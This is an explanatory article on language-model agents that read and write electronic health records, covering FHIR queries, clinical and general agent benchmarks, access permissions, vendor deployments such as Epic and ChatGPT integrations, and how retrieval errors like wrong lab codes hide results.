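# AI agents that work in electronic health records: from general ability to safe clinical use

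## What clinical agents are and what they work with

A clinical agent is a language model that works on a clinical task in several steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. It works mainly in the electronic health record (EHR), the software a hospital or practice uses to store patient information and act on it. A clinician might ask it to find a test result, piece together the history of an illness, draft a referral or prepare a drug order. Few of these systems have reached routine care. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and found the research "largely concentrated in benchmark and controlled evaluation settings".

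People use the word "agent" loosely, so Xu and colleagues set a working test. A system qualifies if it does at least one of four things: runs in a loop where earlier outputs shape later steps, calls outside tools as needed, keeps a memory of the task between steps, or coordinates several roles. A model that answers a medical question in a single turn does not qualify. The test applies to the system around the model, so the same language model can be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another. The test is broad enough that a program with a memory but no access to any record would pass, although tools matter most for work in a health record.

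*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses pneumonia to illustrate the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot can describe the standard hospital treatment for pneumonia caught outside hospital. An agent with access to the record could work out a particular patient's risk scores, look up allergies, possible drug interactions and earlier culture results, and then queue the antibiotics for a physician to review and sign.

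### The agent loop

A run starts with an instruction. The agent issues a tool call, which is a structured request to other software, and uses the response to choose its next call. The run stops when the agent returns a final answer or reaches a step limit. The model only produces text. A separate program, the orchestrator, sends each request to the record system and adds the response to the text the model reads on its next turn.

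*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this loop. The full state of the record, *s*, includes anything the agent has added to it. At turn *t*, the agent chooses a tool call *a*ₜ using only the instruction and the responses so far, *o*₁ to *o*ₜ₋₁. The record then moves to a new state, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and the agent receives the response *o*ₜ. The agent never sees *s* itself. It has to piece together the patient's condition from the searches it runs, much as a doctor does when clicking through a chart, so a kidney test that no search returned cannot affect its later decisions. The agent may also miss part of a result that a search did return, because the *PhysicianBench* orchestrator cuts off responses that are too long.

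The simplest runs take two turns. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the agent must find a patient's record number from a name and date of birth. It sends a search with those details, the server returns the matching entry, and the agent finishes with the number. Their set-up allows at most eight rounds, and in each round the agent must read, write or finish. Harder tasks take much longer, and those in PhysicianBench average 27 tool calls. Errors accumulate over longer runs. If each of 27 calls had an independent 98% chance of being right, only about 58% of runs would be free of errors. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows why skill at single steps is a poor guide to performance on whole tasks. Developers keep the full log of calls, responses and final answer, called the trajectory, to find out where a run went wrong.

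### What the record holds

A health record consists mostly of small coded entries. Jiang and colleagues loaded about five years of data for 100 Stanford patients into their test system, a total of 785,207 entries, or nearly 7,900 per patient. Test results and vital signs made up about 72% of them and drug orders less than 3%. The one number that decides a treatment may therefore be among thousands of irrelevant ones.

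Software reads and writes these entries through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that the major commercial record vendors support. FHIR divides the record into typed items called resources, which link to one another. A laboratory result or a blood pressure reading is an Observation, a diagnosis is a Condition, a drug order is a MedicationRequest, and a visit is an Encounter. A DocumentReference points to a clinical note. An Observation for potassium typically includes a link to the patient, a code for the test, the value with its unit, the time and a status.

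The types have exact meanings that can differ from their everyday ones. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a MedicationRequest records a request for a drug, not proof that anyone gave it. An Observation with the status "entered-in-error" is a mistake in the chart, not a negative result. A visit that has ended has the status "finished", so a search for "completed" visits uses a value that FHIR does not recognise for an Encounter.

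Clinical codes identify what each entry is about. LOINC covers laboratory tests and measurements, and its code for potassium in serum is 2823-3. SNOMED CT covers conditions and much else, ICD covers diagnoses, and RxNorm and the US National Drug Code (NDC) cover drugs. Hospitals also add their own short names. In the tasks that Jiang and colleagues wrote, the code for magnesium is "MG" and the code for blood glucose is "GLU", and the agent gets these codes from a context note that the hospital's record administrators would maintain in practice. A search with the wrong code can return no results, which looks the same as if nobody had run the test.

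The record also contains notes, and most of what they say is not captured in codes. Xu and colleagues give the example of a patient whose family doctor noted forgetfulness ten years ago, whose neurologist wrote five years later that the patient was getting lost, and whose psychiatrist recorded apathy three years after that. Each note is unremarkable alone, but read in order they show the disease. An agent has to assemble that sequence from notes by different authors, each with their own shorthand. It may also have to work out values that the record does not store. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over records, lists severity scores, the interval between two events and the trend in a value as examples.

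### Reading, writing and one small request

An agent can read from the record (in web terms, a GET request), which leaves it unchanged, or write to it (a POST request), for instance by creating an order, a referral, an appointment or a message to the patient. An agent that misreads a result can read it again, but a wrong order stays in the chart, where a nurse or a pharmacist may act on it before anyone notices the mistake. An agent can also write a draft order, which takes effect only when an authorised clinician signs it.

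Take a request that uses both. A clinician asks the agent to check a patient's latest potassium and, if it is low, to prepare a replacement order. Potassium that falls too far can disturb the rhythm of the heart, and hospitals replace it routinely, often by a fixed rule. Jiang and colleagues include a task of this kind with a goal of 3.5 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L) and a dose of 10 mEq by mouth for every 0.1 below the threshold. With the threshold at 3.5 as well, the dose for a measured value *K* is 100 × (3.5 − *K*), and a patient at 3.1 would get 40 mEq. The work breaks down like this:

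1. **Identify the patient.** The agent needs the record number, or a search by name and date of birth that returns exactly one person.
2. **Find the potassium results.** This is an Observation search with the patient's identifier and the right code. The server may return a long list in several pages, and the newest value need not be on the first.
3. **Pick the latest valid one.** The agent has to compare the times at which staff took the samples, leave out entries marked as errors, and check the unit.
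4. **Decide whether it is low.** The threshold comes from the hospital's instructions. If the value is normal, the agent reports it and stops. If no recent result exists, the agent should say so and order nothing on the strength of an old one.
5. **Look for reasons to hold back.** Another potassium order may already be active. Failing kidneys clear potassium poorly, so a standard dose can be dangerous. The dosing rule above takes the potassium value as its only input, and this step comes from ordinary clinical practice.
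6. **Work out the dose** from the rule.
7. **Write the draft order.** This is a new MedicationRequest with the patient, the drug code, the dose and the route.
8. **Confirm and report.** The agent reads the server's response to make sure the draft exists, then tells the clinician the value, its time, the proposed dose and that the order awaits a signature.

Only step 7 changes anything. Any current model can easily do the arithmetic in step 6. Most of the ways the agent could hurt the patient arise in steps 2 to 5, from what it retrieves or fails to look for.

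### Where general agents came from and where they stand

The loop originated outside medicine. In the ReAct method (2022), Shunyu Yao and colleagues had a language model alternate short passages of written reasoning with actions such as a search, reading each result before continuing. AgentBench (2023) tested models working this way in several environments, including an operating system, a database and a web shop. Jiang and colleagues later built their medical test on its code. WebArena (2023) set tasks on working copies of websites. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a paper on agent reliability, observes that WebArena scored only single attempts.

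The test that comes closest to hospital work is tau-bench (2024), which simulates customer service. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes its parts as a simulated customer with a goal, a database that holds the true state of that customer's orders or bookings, and tools for the agent. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, the retail version has 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which write to the database. The agent must also follow the shop's policy.

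Tau-bench's lasting contribution was a stricter metric, pass^k, which is the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of *k* attempts. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt. According to *Beyond pass@1*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, scored 61% on retail tasks with one attempt and 25% when it had to succeed in all eight. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, eight successes in a row would have happened about 2% of the time. The higher figure shows that the model could complete some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

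*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of tau-bench, reports that the original still contains tasks nobody can solve and that its method of adding up scores makes some models look better than they are. By the measure used in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), a newer part of tau-bench about telephone support is quickly becoming less challenging for models, while the airline part is holding up better.

Newer tests have much longer tasks. Those in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take an agent more than 250 steps on a computer desktop on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first edition, and most involve several applications. A person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which also describes Agents' Last Exam, a set of over 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) is more like tau-bench. It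 has 555 tasks in business databases, and an agent passes a task only if it reaches the correct outcome, takes the correct steps and follows the policy. The table gives recent scores. Most come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, and two come from a leaderboard run by the browser-software company Steel.dev.

| Test | What the agent does | High scores reported | Source |
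|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finds obscure facts on the web | 92.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra); 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | Steel.dev, undated; OpenAI, September 2026 |
| CRM-Agent-Bench | Completes tasks in business databases | 83.6% (best of 16 systems) | *CRM-Agent-Bench*, October 2026 |
| WebArena | Completes tasks on websites | 74.3% (WebTactix with DeepSeek v3.2) | Steel.dev, undated |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Works across desktop applications | 72.6%, with partial credit (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI, September 2026 |
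| Agents' Last Exam | Does professional work in real software | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| AutomationBench | Automates business work | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI, September 2026 |

These scores are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the 18.1% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on AutomationBench. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own launch comparison in November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on a business automation test and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. OpenAI has since released a successor to Astra, promising better computer use at lower cost in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Agents have nearly mastered looking things up on these tests, but they still often fail to carry long tasks through to a correct end state. Clinical results so far fit that pattern. In May 2026,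 the best of 12 models on PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks, though it is already some way behind the current models.

### What general tests leave out

A hospital can learn less from a high score on these tests than it might expect. Liu and colleagues note that none of the general agent tests they survey covers healthcare, not even one that gives models 250 tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI applications to outside software. Unfamiliar vocabulary is probably the easier part of the problem.

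The database in tau-bench is true by construction, but a health record is a partial account of a person. It may lack results that another hospital never sent, and still list drugs that the patient stopped taking months ago. Cuturrufo and colleagues accept a conclusion that something is absent only after a search that demonstrably covered everything in scope, and even that search proves only that the record lacks the entry. Benchmarks for medical agents tend to remove some of these gaps and errors. When Jiang and colleagues prepared their patient records, they dropped diagnoses with a missing field and set missing procedure quantities to one. They also removed orders for drugs to take "as needed", so that the remaining orders would more closely match what patients had received.

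Failing to act also has different consequences in clinical work than in a shop. If a shop's agent leaves an exchange unfinished, the customer complains and tries again. But if the agent in the potassium example searches with the wrong code, finds nothing and reports no problem, the patient goes untreated and nobody is likely to complain. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) raises the concern that a missed medication or a misattributed laboratory value could mislead later decisions, but does not measure this risk. A plain success rate cannot show it either, because harmless mistakes and dangerous omissions both score zero.

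Clinical agents must also obey the law, whereas an agent that breaks the airline's refund policy in tau-bench only fails the task. Privacy statutes such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe govern who may see a hospital's data. Xu and colleagues also argue that clinicians must be able to review what an agent proposes and must keep final authority over it, which is why step 7 produces a draft order. A step where the agent stops before finishing and waits for someone else to take responsibility is unnecessary in a general test.

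Finally, a patient's condition and record can change while an agent works. In the formal loop above, the record changes only when the agent writes to it, so even a realistic medical test omits changes from other sources. General tests mostly do the same. The telephone-support part of tau-bench is a partial exception because the simulated customer also has tools, but the agent guides the customer in using them. GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes for each OSWorld 2.0 task in OpenAI's timing simulations. In that time on a ward, the laboratory can post a new potassium value, or a colleague can order the same potassium replacement the agent is about to order. An agent that read the chart at the start of a long task would need to read it again just before writing to it.

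## Connecting an agent to a live health record

Before the agent in the potassium example runs its first search, the hospital has to decide whose account the agent will use and what data that account may access. One example is the link between ChatGPT and Epic, the largest US vendor of record software. OpenAI announced the link on September 1 in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), as part of ChatGPT for Healthcare, a workspace for hospitals and clinics.

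### From sign-in to data

According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the hospital's Epic team first downloads OpenAI's app and switches it on, and an administrator enters the FHIR base URL, the address where the record system accepts FHIR requests. The administrator then publishes the connection to selected roles in the workspace. OpenAI tells hospitals to complete these steps on a test system with synthetic patients before repeating them on the live one.

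Each clinician must still sign in with their own Epic account before they can see a chart through ChatGPT. They do this through OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise one program to use another without giving it their password. The record system then issues an access token, a string of characters sent with every request. The token is tied to one user, one app and one set of permissions, and it expires after a while.

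SMART on FHIR, a standard that applies OAuth to health records, expresses these permissions as short strings called scopes. The scope `patient/Observation.rs` lets a program read and search one patient's test results. Changing "patient" to "user" extends the scope to every patient whose chart the signed-in person may open, and changing it to "system" lets the program work with no one signed in. For the potassium task, an agent would need to read Observations and MedicationRequests, and it would need `patient/MedicationRequest.c` ("c" for create) to write the draft order. OpenAI's connection is read-only for now, so it cannot place orders, change the record or message patients.

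A scope sets only an upper limit on what an agent can access, because the record system also applies the clinician's own permissions. If Epic blocks a nurse from a restricted chart, the nurse cannot open it through ChatGPT either.

Next, the agent needs the patient's identity. When a clinician starts a SMART app from an open chart, the record system can pass the patient's identifier along with the token. In some deployments, OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT that runs inside the chart. In the ordinary ChatGPT window, the clinician includes a record number or full name in the request. This is convenient away from the chart, but if the clinician gives a name, the agent has to match it to the right patient.

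The agent can then send its potassium search. The server checks the token and the clinician's permissions, then returns the entries that both allow.

A record system normally logs which user opened which patient's data, through which app and when. ChatGPT for Healthcare also has audit logs, but OpenAI's announcement does not describe what they contain. Healthcare IT Leaders' *Epic UGM 2026* (2026), a consultancy's advice to hospitals, recommends an audit trail of the agent's actions, the data behind each one, and the time of any human approval or correction. The record system's log supplies only part of that. It can show that the agent fetched the potassium results at 9:14, but not whether the model used the newest value or an older one. An investigator would also need the agent's trajectory and a way to match it to the log.

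### What narrow permissions can prevent

"Least privilege" means giving a program only the access its job requires. Suppose an agent looking up a patient's potassium result confuses two patients with the same name. If its access token covers every chart the clinician may open, the search succeeds and the clinician sees the wrong patient's result. The server would refuse that request if the token covered only the right patient. Similarly, if the agent wrongly decides that the patient needs a replacement dose of potassium, a read-only connection lets it recommend the dose, but a person would still have to place the order.

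Least privilege limits the damage an agent's errors can do, but it does little to prevent them. Permission settings don't stop an agent from searching with the wrong code or overlooking a record on the second page of results. Even a read-only agent can harm a patient if a clinician acts on its faulty summary.

Hospitals can also make permissions too narrow. An agent that cannot read drug orders cannot check whether a potassium order is already active. Some servers reject such a search. Others leave out any records the user is not allowed to see, so the agent gets the same empty list it would get for a patient with no orders.

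Some agents have no clinician to sign in for them. Pennic (2026) reports in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* that Amazon's agents for appointments, prescription refills and portal passwords are now generally available. Patients who call have no staff account in Epic, so the set-up guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has the hospital's Epic administrator configure a background user with permissions for every interface the product needs. The more narrowly the administrator limits that account, the fewer patients and functions an error could affect. Healthcare IT Leaders warns that a "poorly scoped service account" can turn one error into a repeated one. Such an account also makes the log less informative, because no individual clinician's name appears beside the request.

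### Three routes into the record

The most direct route, described above, is for software to send FHIR requests to the record system. FHIR is one kind of application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that a system accepts from other software. In 2025 Epic said its published specifications included over 800 free APIs, and it offered developers test records to try requests on.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) can add a layer on top of such an interface. An MCP server gives the agent a list of tools with descriptions, such as one that fetches laboratory results. When the agent calls that tool, the server turns the call into a FHIR search and returns the result. A developer can build the server once and use it with many AI applications. The server still needs the record system's permission for everything it does.

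In the third route, the agent works through the screen instead of a programming interface. It looks at a picture of the screen, chooses where to click or what to type, and then looks at the new screen. In principle it can reach any function a human user can. But OAuth scopes do not govern clicks, so an agent working in a nurse's session can do whatever the nurse's account allows. To approximate least privilege, the hospital would have to give the agent its own restricted account.

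*Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports a discussion of the choice between these routes on November 18, 2026 at HLTH, a health technology conference in Las Vegas. Brendan Keeler, who leads the interoperability practice at HTD Health, said that "MCP is just an API" and argued that it would be limited to the capabilities a record system already makes accessible. If Epic's interface had no function for moving an infusion appointment, for instance, an MCP tool built on it could not move one either. Keeler added that software that operates the screen can sometimes reach more of a workflow, which gives developers a reason to use it when a function is missing.

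Seth Howard, Epic's executive vice president of research and development, answered that direct connections can be faster and cheaper to run than software that navigates screens on a virtual machine. He accepted that screen automation is sometimes useful but generally preferred a direct connection where one exists.

Both can be right. Howard's comparison assumes a task that either route can complete. The direct route has the advantage there because a potassium search takes one request, while a screen agent has to interpret a new image after nearly every click. Keeler was talking about tasks that the direct route does not support. His point matters more to a hospital choosing a product, because a fast connection doesn't help if the agent cannot finish the job through it.

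Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's third-party relations, said at the same session that the company would build "incoming" MCP connections to let outside agents use Epic, in addition to the "outgoing" ones already planned for 2027. She gave no month for the incoming connections and did not say which clinical or administrative functions they would offer. The moderator raised complaints, reported by the news outlet STAT, that outside developers and hospital customers had struggled to get access or help. Howard replied that patients and health systems decide which applications connect to their information. Keeler acknowledged that Epic had changed its developer support programme, but said some developers still worried about the intellectual property terms.

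### What is in use, on trial or only planned

Epic's own agents have a head start because they run inside the record system. MedCity News (2026) describes three of them: Art helps clinicians with documentation and coding, Emmie helps patients with tasks such as scheduling and understanding test results, and Penny handles billing work. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) puts Epic's share of the acute-care record market at 43.7% and reports that more than 300 organisations use its AI summaries of patient records. In an Epic survey, 68% of users said that summaries including notes from other organisations had shown them patient information they would not otherwise have found. This is encouraging, but users would probably not notice what a summary left out.

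Art also drafts notes explaining test results to patients at Memorial Hermann, a health system in Houston, where clinicians review and edit them (Memorial Hermann, 2026). In Ergo Visit, Epic's redesigned outpatient visit, Art can already draft orders, which OpenAI's connection cannot do. Epic describes a visit with a patient recovering from heart surgery in which Art drafted orders for the ointments and medications that the clinician had discussed. The trial is tiny. Four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana began using Ergo Visit on August 3, and *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) counts five more physicians piloting it elsewhere.

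Agent Factory lets hospitals build their own agents inside Epic without writing code. Epic previewed it in March 2026, and early adopters now have agents in live use. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) calls Advocate Health's agents "autonomous", but they do quite different jobs. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes one that summarises a patient's history and medications for a pharmacist, who then verifies the drug orders. It also describes others that automate parts of infusion scheduling and of the messages that prepare patients for treatment. The pharmacist can catch a bad summary before it affects anyone, but a wrong message may go straight to the patient.

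The evidence from these early sites is thin. ECU Health in North Carolina reports saving about 20 hours of chart review a week. HLTH and Fierce Healthcare attribute the saving to an agent that summarises transfer requests, while Epic attributes it to one that prepares summaries for discharge rounds. ECU Health also reports that the transfer agent has produced no hallucinations since it went live, but HLTH does not explain how anyone checked, and a summary without hallucinations can still omit important facts. Users of the discharge agent complained that its summaries were too long, and they became much more satisfied once ECU Health adjusted the prompt.

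Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reports that Epic's agents Art, Emmie and Penny, along with agents that hospitals build, can now also work outside the record, getting information and performing tasks in other companies' software. Developers will be able to distribute ready-made connectors through Epic's app marketplace from March 2027, according to Deans. The most ambitious and least developed idea is to use agents for routine visits. Diaz (2026), in *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*, reports that Epic is considering this as a way to reduce appointment delays when staff are short.

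Oracle, which also sells record systems, has the closest equivalent to Art. *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review* (Pennic, 2026) describes additions to Oracle's Clinical AI Agent in the United States. In March Oracle credited the agent's note drafting with saving US doctors more than 200,000 hours in just over a year, but this figure doesn't measure the quality of the notes. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot listens to visits, and HIT Consultant reports that Stanford Medicine uses it with an Atropos Health agent that adds summaries of evidence from past patients' data.

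Anthropic and Google have mostly entered hospitals through record vendors. Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic* presents Epic as a customer for Claude models. Since 2022, Google has worked with Meditech, another vendor, on search and summaries inside Meditech's record system.

| Product | Status in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's AI chart summaries | Live at over 300 organisations (August) | Fierce Healthcare |
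| Oracle Clinical AI Agent | Live in the US; chart review added in August | Pennic |
| Dragon Copilot with Atropos Health's agent | Live at Stanford Medicine (March) | HIT Consultant |
| Amazon Connect Health agents | Generally available (November) | Pennic |
| ChatGPT connection to Epic | Available to approved organisations; pilot at UCSF Health (September) | OpenAI |
| Agent Factory | Live at early adopters; wide release planned for 2027 | Fierce Healthcare |
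| Epic Connectors | Launched in October | Landi |
| Ergo Visit | Pilot with nine clinicians (August) | Epic; Hughes |
| Oracle's scheduling agents | Planned | Oracle |
| Incoming MCP connections to Epic | Announced for 2027 | Deans |
| Epic's agents for routine visits | Under exploration (October) | Diaz |

### OpenAI's safety ratings

OpenAI published a safety evaluation with its Epic connection, in which physicians rated ChatGPT's responses in 27 clinical uses of record data, including medication review, clinical timelines and handoff summaries. They judged 99.1% of responses safe across 4,363 ratings, so about 39 ratings were not "safe".

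The sample is large enough that, if the ratings were independent, the true share of unsafe ones would probably lie between 0.7% and 1.2%. The bigger concern is that OpenAI reports the number of ratings but not the number of separate responses. If several physicians rated each response, the 39 unsafe ratings could come from a handful of responses that everyone thought dangerous, or from 39 responses on which one physician disagreed with the others.

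OpenAI does not break the figure down by use either. Each use had about 162 ratings on average. If medication review had that many and received all 39 unsafe ratings, about a quarter of its ratings would be unsafe, while the overall figure would still be 99.1%. Nothing in the announcement rules out this extreme case.

OpenAI also does not report how severe the unsafe responses were. One might omit a routine follow-up appointment, while another might omit an allergy to the drug the clinician is about to prescribe. OpenAI does not explain how it chose the cases, and short, tidy charts would make the task much easier than the records of patients with several chronic illnesses and decades of notes. It also does not say whether the physicians had the full chart. A physician who sees only the summary can spot a dangerous recommendation but will usually miss an omission, and omissions are one of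 the main risks when an agent condenses a long record.

The announcement does not name the model version that physicians rated. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* mentions only that GPT-5 models powered the product when OpenAI first announced it in January. A separate evaluation covered questions based on large US healthcare datasets. For each of the five data sources, more than 93% of responses had "good" or better accuracy, but this does not show how well ChatGPT reads an individual patient's chart.

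The 99.1% figure also has no comparison group. Clinicians miss things in charts too, especially when they have only a few minutes before a visit, so the figure could be better or worse than current practice. A fair test would have clinicians summarize the same charts with and without ChatGPT, then have reviewers who know the full records grade the summaries without knowing which ones used it. UCSF Health, the pilot partner, says its frontline teams are helping to validate the connection in practice, and that work would be a good setting for such a test.

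## Finding facts in the record and recognising what is missing

Once the record system accepts an agent's requests, the agent still has to work out what to request. A clinician may ask in ordinary language whether a patient's potassium is low, but the server needs a resource type and a few exact filters. It responds just as promptly when a filter is badly chosen.

### From a question to a query

For the potassium request, the search might look like this:

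`Observation?patient=4821&code=2823-3&date=ge2026-12-01&_sort=-date`

This query retrieves Observations with the LOINC code for serum potassium. The patient number is the server's own identifier, which often differs from the record number a clinician types. The date filter keeps results from December 1 onward ("ge" stands for "greater than or equal to"), and the last part sorts them newest first.

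An agent can easily choose the wrong resource type. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to count how often a patient's ostomy output (fluid leaving through a surgical opening in the abdomen) appeared in the record. An ostomy sounds like a procedure, so the agent fetched 98 Procedure entries, found none that matched and answered zero. The record held 68 of these measurements, stored as Observations.

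Dates cause errors because people rarely give them in full. *FHIRPath-QA* (Frew, Bheda and Tripp, 2026) reports that, for some models, up to 30% of errors were queries that were correct except for the date filter. One question asked for a patient's last intravenous prescription "until last year", with the current date set to September 2137 (MIMIC-IV shifts its dates to protect patient privacy). The model set the cut-off at the end of 2137 instead of 2136, so it returned a prescription from the current date.

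Many questions also need more than one search. A MedicationRequest may name its drug directly or only point to a separate Medication resource that holds the name. One agent in FHIR-AgentBench had to count a patient's prescriptions for famotidine, a stomach-acid drug, during the last hospital stay. It fetched all 77 drug orders, looked for the name inside each one and answered zero. It missed the one famotidine order because the name was in a separate resource that the agent never looked up. For questions about a particular visit, the agent must likewise find the Encounter before it can search for the entries linked to it.

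The last step is to compute the answer from whatever came back.

### Four routes to the same fact

An agent can write precise FHIR queries like the one above, or query the hospital's database in SQL, the standard language for data in tables. It can also search the text of clinical notes, or fetch a broad set of entries and write a short program to sort through them.

The first approach to finding facts in the record was to query it with SQL. EHRSQL, a benchmark from 2022, paired about 24,000 questions with SQL queries over hospital databases. The questions came from hospital staff, and some had no answer in the database. SQL suits this work because one statement can join several tables and count the result. But hospitals arrange their tables differently, so a query written for one may fail at another, and outside software rarely gets direct access to the database. EHRAgent (2024) had a model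 write code, run it, read the result or the error message, and try again. Later agents kept that loop and applied it to FHIR. *CliniCARE-Bench* still includes SQL as a capped, read-only fallback for facts that the clinical tools do not reach.

Frew and colleagues compared broad retrieval with precise queries on the same questions. In one set-up, the model fetched the relevant types of resource and read them. In the other, it wrote a query in FHIRPath, a language for picking values out of FHIR data, and ordinary software ran the query. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 630,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per question when it read the data, and about 1,600 when it wrote a query.

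The accuracy results are less lopsided. On questions in clinicians' language, o4-mini got 33% right by reading and 35% by querying. Reading failed to produce an answer on 36% of the questions, mostly because the records were too large for the model to take in at once. When failures are excluded for both methods, reading was 51% accurate and querying 39%. If the record fits in the model's input, seeing the data evidently helps more than guessing what the data look like.

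Training on example queries greatly reduced this disadvantage. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 27% to 79% on new phrasings of question types it had trained on, but its performance got worse on resource types missing from its training. The models in this comparison are small and now old, so the trade-off between the two routes is more informative than the scores.

Notes are the least tested route. The agent has to search them by wording, and a search for "forgetful" will miss "memory complaints". Some facts need both kinds of source. In one CliniCARE-Bench scenario, the agent has to distinguish the time a doctor ordered a CT scan from the time the scan took place, and confirm the latter against the radiology report where possible. The benchmark's notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports, and don't include the running notes of family doctors and specialists, where a slow decline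 like the dementia example would appear. The benchmark also does not compare note search with the other routes, so we cannot tell from its scores how much the notes contributed.

### How a potassium result disappears

Suppose a patient's potassium was 3.1 this morning, but the hospital files the result under its own code, "K". The agent searches for potassium by its LOINC code, 2823-3. The server correctly returns an empty list, because no entry has that code. The agent then tells the clinician that nobody has measured the patient's potassium.

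Lee and colleagues recorded the same failure with a different measurement. Their agent had to find the first time that day when a patient's respiratory rate was below 23. It searched for LOINC code 9279-1, found nothing and concluded that no such observation existed. The hospital had recorded a rate of 21 at 2 a.m. under its local code, 220210.

A malformed parameter can have the same effect. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, one bad search parameter or wrongly typed reference can silently return nothing and derail otherwise correct reasoning. An agent that enters the hospital's record number where the server requires its own identifier would find no potassium, sodium or any other results. Some servers ignore filters they do not recognise. A misspelt date filter could then return potassium values from years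 ago, which is arguably worse because they look like a valid answer.

The agent can catch the wrong code if it treats an empty list as a reason to check its search:

1. **Drop the code.** Search for all of the patient's laboratory Observations in the same period.
2. **List the codes that appear**, with their display names, and look for any that could mean potassium. Here the list would include "K".
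3. **Check what each code measures.** LOINC has separate codes for potassium in serum, whole blood and urine, and a urine result cannot answer this question.
4. **Search again** with every suitable code.
5. **If there is still nothing, look for a companion test.** Laboratories usually measure sodium and potassium on the same sample. A sodium result from this morning with no potassium beside it suggests that the list of codes is still incomplete. If there are no laboratory results at all, the patient identifier, the dates or the agent's permissions may be wrong.
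6. **Report the search as well as the result.** "No potassium result under these three codes since December 1" tells the clinician what to doubt.

In the respiratory example, the second step would have found the local code because the entry's display name was "Respiratory Rate". Names are useful for discovering codes but work badly as the final filter. Lee and colleagues found that agents often filtered laboratory results by name instead of code and got incomplete answers. Drug names can also be inconsistent, with the same drug appearing as both "Lorazepam" and "LORazepam" in the raw data.

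This check takes a few extra calls and still depends on the agent seeing every page of results. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) introduced faults, including missed pages, unsupported parameters and incomplete histories, to test whether clinical agents recover.

### Finding the entries and answering the question

FHIR-AgentBench is useful because it grades the search separately from the answer. Lee and colleagues took 2,931 questions from a later version of EHRSQL and matched them to real, de-identified MIMIC-IV records in FHIR format. Each question comes with a list of the entries needed to answer it. Recall is the share of the listed entries that the agent retrieved, and precision is the share of the retrieved entries that were on the list.

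The average patient's record has about 9,000 entries, or roughly 3 million tokens, so no tested model could simply read it all. Yet 80% of the questions need two entries or fewer. About 24% of the questions have an empty answer, and the researchers deliberately kept these because in many benchmarks there is always something to find.

They tried five strategies with o4-mini. In the one-pass versions, the agent retrieved data once and then had to answer. In the others, it could look at the results and search again. "Fetch by type" means retrieving every entry of one resource type for the patient.

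| Strategy | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct FHIR query, one pass | 46% | 43% | 25% |
| Fetch by type, one pass | 41% | 58% | 22% |
| Fetch by type, then code, one pass | 41% | 58% | 33% |
| Fetch by type, several turns | 33% | 71% | 20% |
| Fetch by type and code, several turns | 35% | 68% | 50% |

In the last two rows, both agents retrieved about 70% of what they needed, but the one that could run code answered two and a half times as many questions correctly. The agent without code had most of the right entries but could not pick the answer out of them. Extra entries also did harm. Among questions where an agent had retrieved everything it needed, its answers were better when it had retrieved fewer extra entries.

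Direct queries did badly, but the comparison is a little unfair because Lee and colleagues tested them only in one pass, so an agent that got an empty list could not try another code. The detailed results suggest how much this matters for the potassium example. With direct queries, o4-mini correctly answered 82% of questions about visits but only 2% of those that depended on Observations. It also correctly answered 41% of the questions whose answer was empty, though some of those successes may be luck, because a failed search also returns nothing.

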